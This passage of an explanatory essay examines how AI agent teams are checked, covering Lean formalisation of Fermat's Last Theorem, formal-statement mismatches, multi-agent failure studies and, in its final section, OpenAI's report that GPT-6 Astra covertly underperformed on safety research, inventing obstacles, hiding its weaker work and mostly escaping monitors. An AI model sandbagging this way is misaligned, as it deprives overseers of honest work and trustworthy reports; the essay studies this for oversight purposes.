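A much larger example is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version that Lean can check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this took eleven days, 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics.

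Anthropic reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a shared graph of statements. Each statement links to the ones its proof relies on, so an agent can work on any unproved statement without waiting for the rest. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, says agents without such a graph also duplicated work. Both organisations credit the platform for the success, and they may be right, but nobody ran a controlled comparison.

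Unlike the workers in Ought's tree, these agents could see the whole graph and search it for results to reuse. But each proof still used only the statements of the results below it, not their proofs. This is safe because mathematics is monotonic, so nothing another agent finds can overturn a proved theorem.

Even here, checking every piece wasn't enough. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements it relies on are true. Suppose the proof of statement A uses B, and the proof of B uses A. Both proofs pass, but neither statement has been established. So when the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent told the project's readers to wait for an independent recheck that would include a search for such loops. The team recompiled all the proofs and then built them as a single Lean project, and two outside checking programs accepted the result. The synthesis needed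 its own check, but a computer could do it. A clean build takes about six hours on a large machine.

Lean can't determine in advance whether a lemma is true, and an agent that tries to prove a false one wastes its time. So other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, and another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. Copies of one model can evidently catch some of each other's mistakes, despite the evidence that their errors are correlated. This is easier when a single counterexample can disprove a statement, because nobody has to outvote the reviewer who was wrong. If every reviewer had missed the mistake, the agents would have lost hours but would not have proved a false theorem. It is hard to tell how often reviews failed, because Claude chose most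 of the excerpts that Anthropic published.

The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. An agent also underestimated one lemma, labelling it a few days' work when its proof, as stated, depended on a result expected to take months. Partial global planning, the Amherst group's scheme for coordinating nodes, would have worked poorly with such estimates. The errors probably mattered less with the shared graph, since an agent could always move to another open statement.

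Proving each statement separately also produced a lot of repetition. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of ones in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition makes the proof hard for people to read or maintain, though it doesn't affect correctness.

### What a person still has to read

A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematicians intended. Google DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, posted on 2 December 2026, illustrates this.

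Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems, and each system discussed here has a finite "class group" that measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. DeepMind's result concerns a family of systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Each of their class groups has at least one element that gives the identity when five copies of the element are combined. The result is a proof that the average number of such elements per group is exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted.

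A team of agents called Cogentic, running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, found DeepMind's claimed proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind also checked the main theorems in Lean. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), the result and a companion paper run to 261 pages.

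With the Lean proof, a reader doesn't have to follow every argument in those pages but does have to understand the formal statement and its definitions. There are infinitely many of these fields, so the statement has to order them by size and specify what the average approaches as more of them are included. It also has to define the class group correctly. If the statement were only that the average never exceeds 3, for instance, Lean could accept a valid proof of something weaker than the intended theorem. Outside mathematicians will be able to check the formal statement against the intended theorem once DeepMind posts the Lean code, which it had not done by 5 December.

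Such mismatches may already have happened. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers and said that Lean had verified about 42% of them. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the formal statements appeared weaker than those in the papers, or appeared to cover only part of the result. He had not confirmed this himself. He also said that no automatic check can establish that a formal statement matches the one in the paper, so experts have to read the Lean code. For this release, they would have to read the formal statements for about 300 papers.

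The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it needs only basic arithmetic. Several of the famous theorems that Claude proved along the way are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general ones. But these restrictions can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement doesn't mention any of them. A person can therefore read one line and rely on 13 million others. Most questions that an overseer would want to settle, such as whether a model is safe to release, can't be fully stated in one line of familiar terms.

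The reader must also know which assumptions a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a function for cutting up text whose mathematical definition and compiled code gave different results in an extreme case. This produced a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used a feature that accepts the compiled code's result as an extra assumption, so the kernel wasn't at fault. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions reveals the extra one. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions.

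Successful proofs are also weak evidence of how often the method works, since a company can announce the problems its agents solved and leave out the rest. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports that an earlier DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Newer systems would surely do better, but the reports on Cogentic give no comparable count of attempts.

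### How agent teams fail without a checker

For most work, someone has to read the records of a run to find out what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read such records from seven systems of cooperating language-model agents, which worked mainly on software, mathematics and office tasks. Six, using models such as GPT-4o, failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

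The researchers developed their categories while reading more than 150 records, many of them thousands of lines long. In the first trial, three people who applied the categories separately hardly agreed, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they revised the definitions, the score rose to 0.88. A language model then applied the categories to more runs, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

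The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups. An early version of the study covered about 200 runs, and the final version covers 1,642:

| Group | Examples | Share of failures, early version | Share of failures, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring a requirement, repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop | 42% | 44% |
| Coordination | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning | 37% | 32% |
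| Verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly | 21% | 24% |

The verification failures contrast most directly with Lean. In one run, a team wrote a chess program, and the agent responsible for checking it made sure that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess, as the user wanted it to.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how the teams are organised and that better models alone won't remove them all. Their repairs to roles and structure helped, in one case by 15.6%, but didn't make the systems reliable. But their failure counts don't show that dividing the work caused the failures. In the early version of the paper, repeated steps made up about 17% of failures, and actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning made up another 14%. A single agent can make both kinds of mistake, and they didn't classify the failures of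 single agents on the same tasks.

The list also has no category for a split that leaves something out, or for correct pieces that are combined badly, so such failures may be counted under other headings. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) does count decomposition errors. They caused 34% of failures in one coding system and none in two others, though the percentages suggest samples of only a few dozen failures each. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine the information spread among them, as happened with the top node in Lesser's testbed.

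The types of failure researchers find also depend on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while building and maintaining such systems. About 63% were of types that Cemri and colleagues' list doesn't include. The size of Cemri and colleagues' collection is also slightly uncertain, since *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found 1,242 runs in the public data file. The categories can still be useful, but an overseer shouldn't read "24% verification" as the chance that a given failure comes from poor checking.

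### Research tools and the work of choosing what matters

Companies that build agent teams report similar problems. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent splits a question, sends other agents to search the web and combines what they find. Early versions started 50 agents for simple questions. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates, a problem Lesser's group had seen in its programs four decades earlier.

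Vague instructions from the lead agent also caused problems. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Even if each agent searched well, the lead agent could still end up with overlapping material and gaps. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each helper a clear goal, boundaries and a format for its answer.

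Anthropic reports that a team of agents did 90% better than a single agent on its own test. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from dividing it. A fair comparison would give both the same number of tokens, as some of the controlled experiments did.

Combining research findings also requires deciding which ones matter. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving six recent models tasks from its own work and having staff grade the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused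 existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Errors of emphasis are hard to catch by checking a report piece by piece. Suppose a report makes 30 accurate statements but its summary covers only the five least important. Thirty judges who each check one statement will approve all of them, and a judge who compares the summary with those five statements will approve it too. Catching the error takes someone who knows enough about the question to see that the summary should have covered other statements.

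Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that compares several answers and picks one for the final report could therefore discard the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Fable. A good benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can be left to combine answers. These results reflect one organisation's tasks and standards, but Epoch, unlike the companies, wasn't grading its own product.

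### A worker that holds back

All the failures so far could have happened to agents that were trying to help, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported a case in which its model apparently wasn't trying to. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as research to make models more capable, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

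An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. So the benevolence assumption could fail without the model having a hostile aim, because it objected to a task and didn't say so.

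OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which would be difficult to spot in a single piece of work. Out of 100 items described as safety research, about 90 remained unfinished, but about 84 would have remained unfinished under the other description. Only about one unfinished item in 15 is therefore attributable to the change of description, and nothing shows which one. A researcher would need roughly 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically, assuming that the items are independent.

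OpenAI could make this comparison because it controlled the descriptions and could grade the results. An overseer with a real project has only one version of each task. If an agent reports that a subtask is impossible, the overseer can ask a second copy of the same model, but that copy may well have the same objection. Even Lean would offer only partial protection. It would reject any attempt to prove a false theorem, but a model that held back could still leave a true theorem unproved, and the overseer couldn't tell whether the theorem was too hard or the model hadn't really tried.

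Splitting work into small pieces might reduce this gap, because a worker who sees only a short coding task may not know that it belongs to safety research. However, hiding the purpose would also leave the model less able to object openly when it has good reason to. Splitting would not help if the model recognised the purpose from the code itself.

Outsiders depend on OpenAI for all of this evidence. The company's launch page for the same model, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the best-aligned in the world. Both descriptions could be accurate if other models are worse, but a buyer who had read only the launch page would hardly expect the model to hold back on safety work. The November report is more credible than the launch page because a company has little reason to invent unfavourable results about its own product. However, the report covers only the behaviour that staff noticed and chose to measure.
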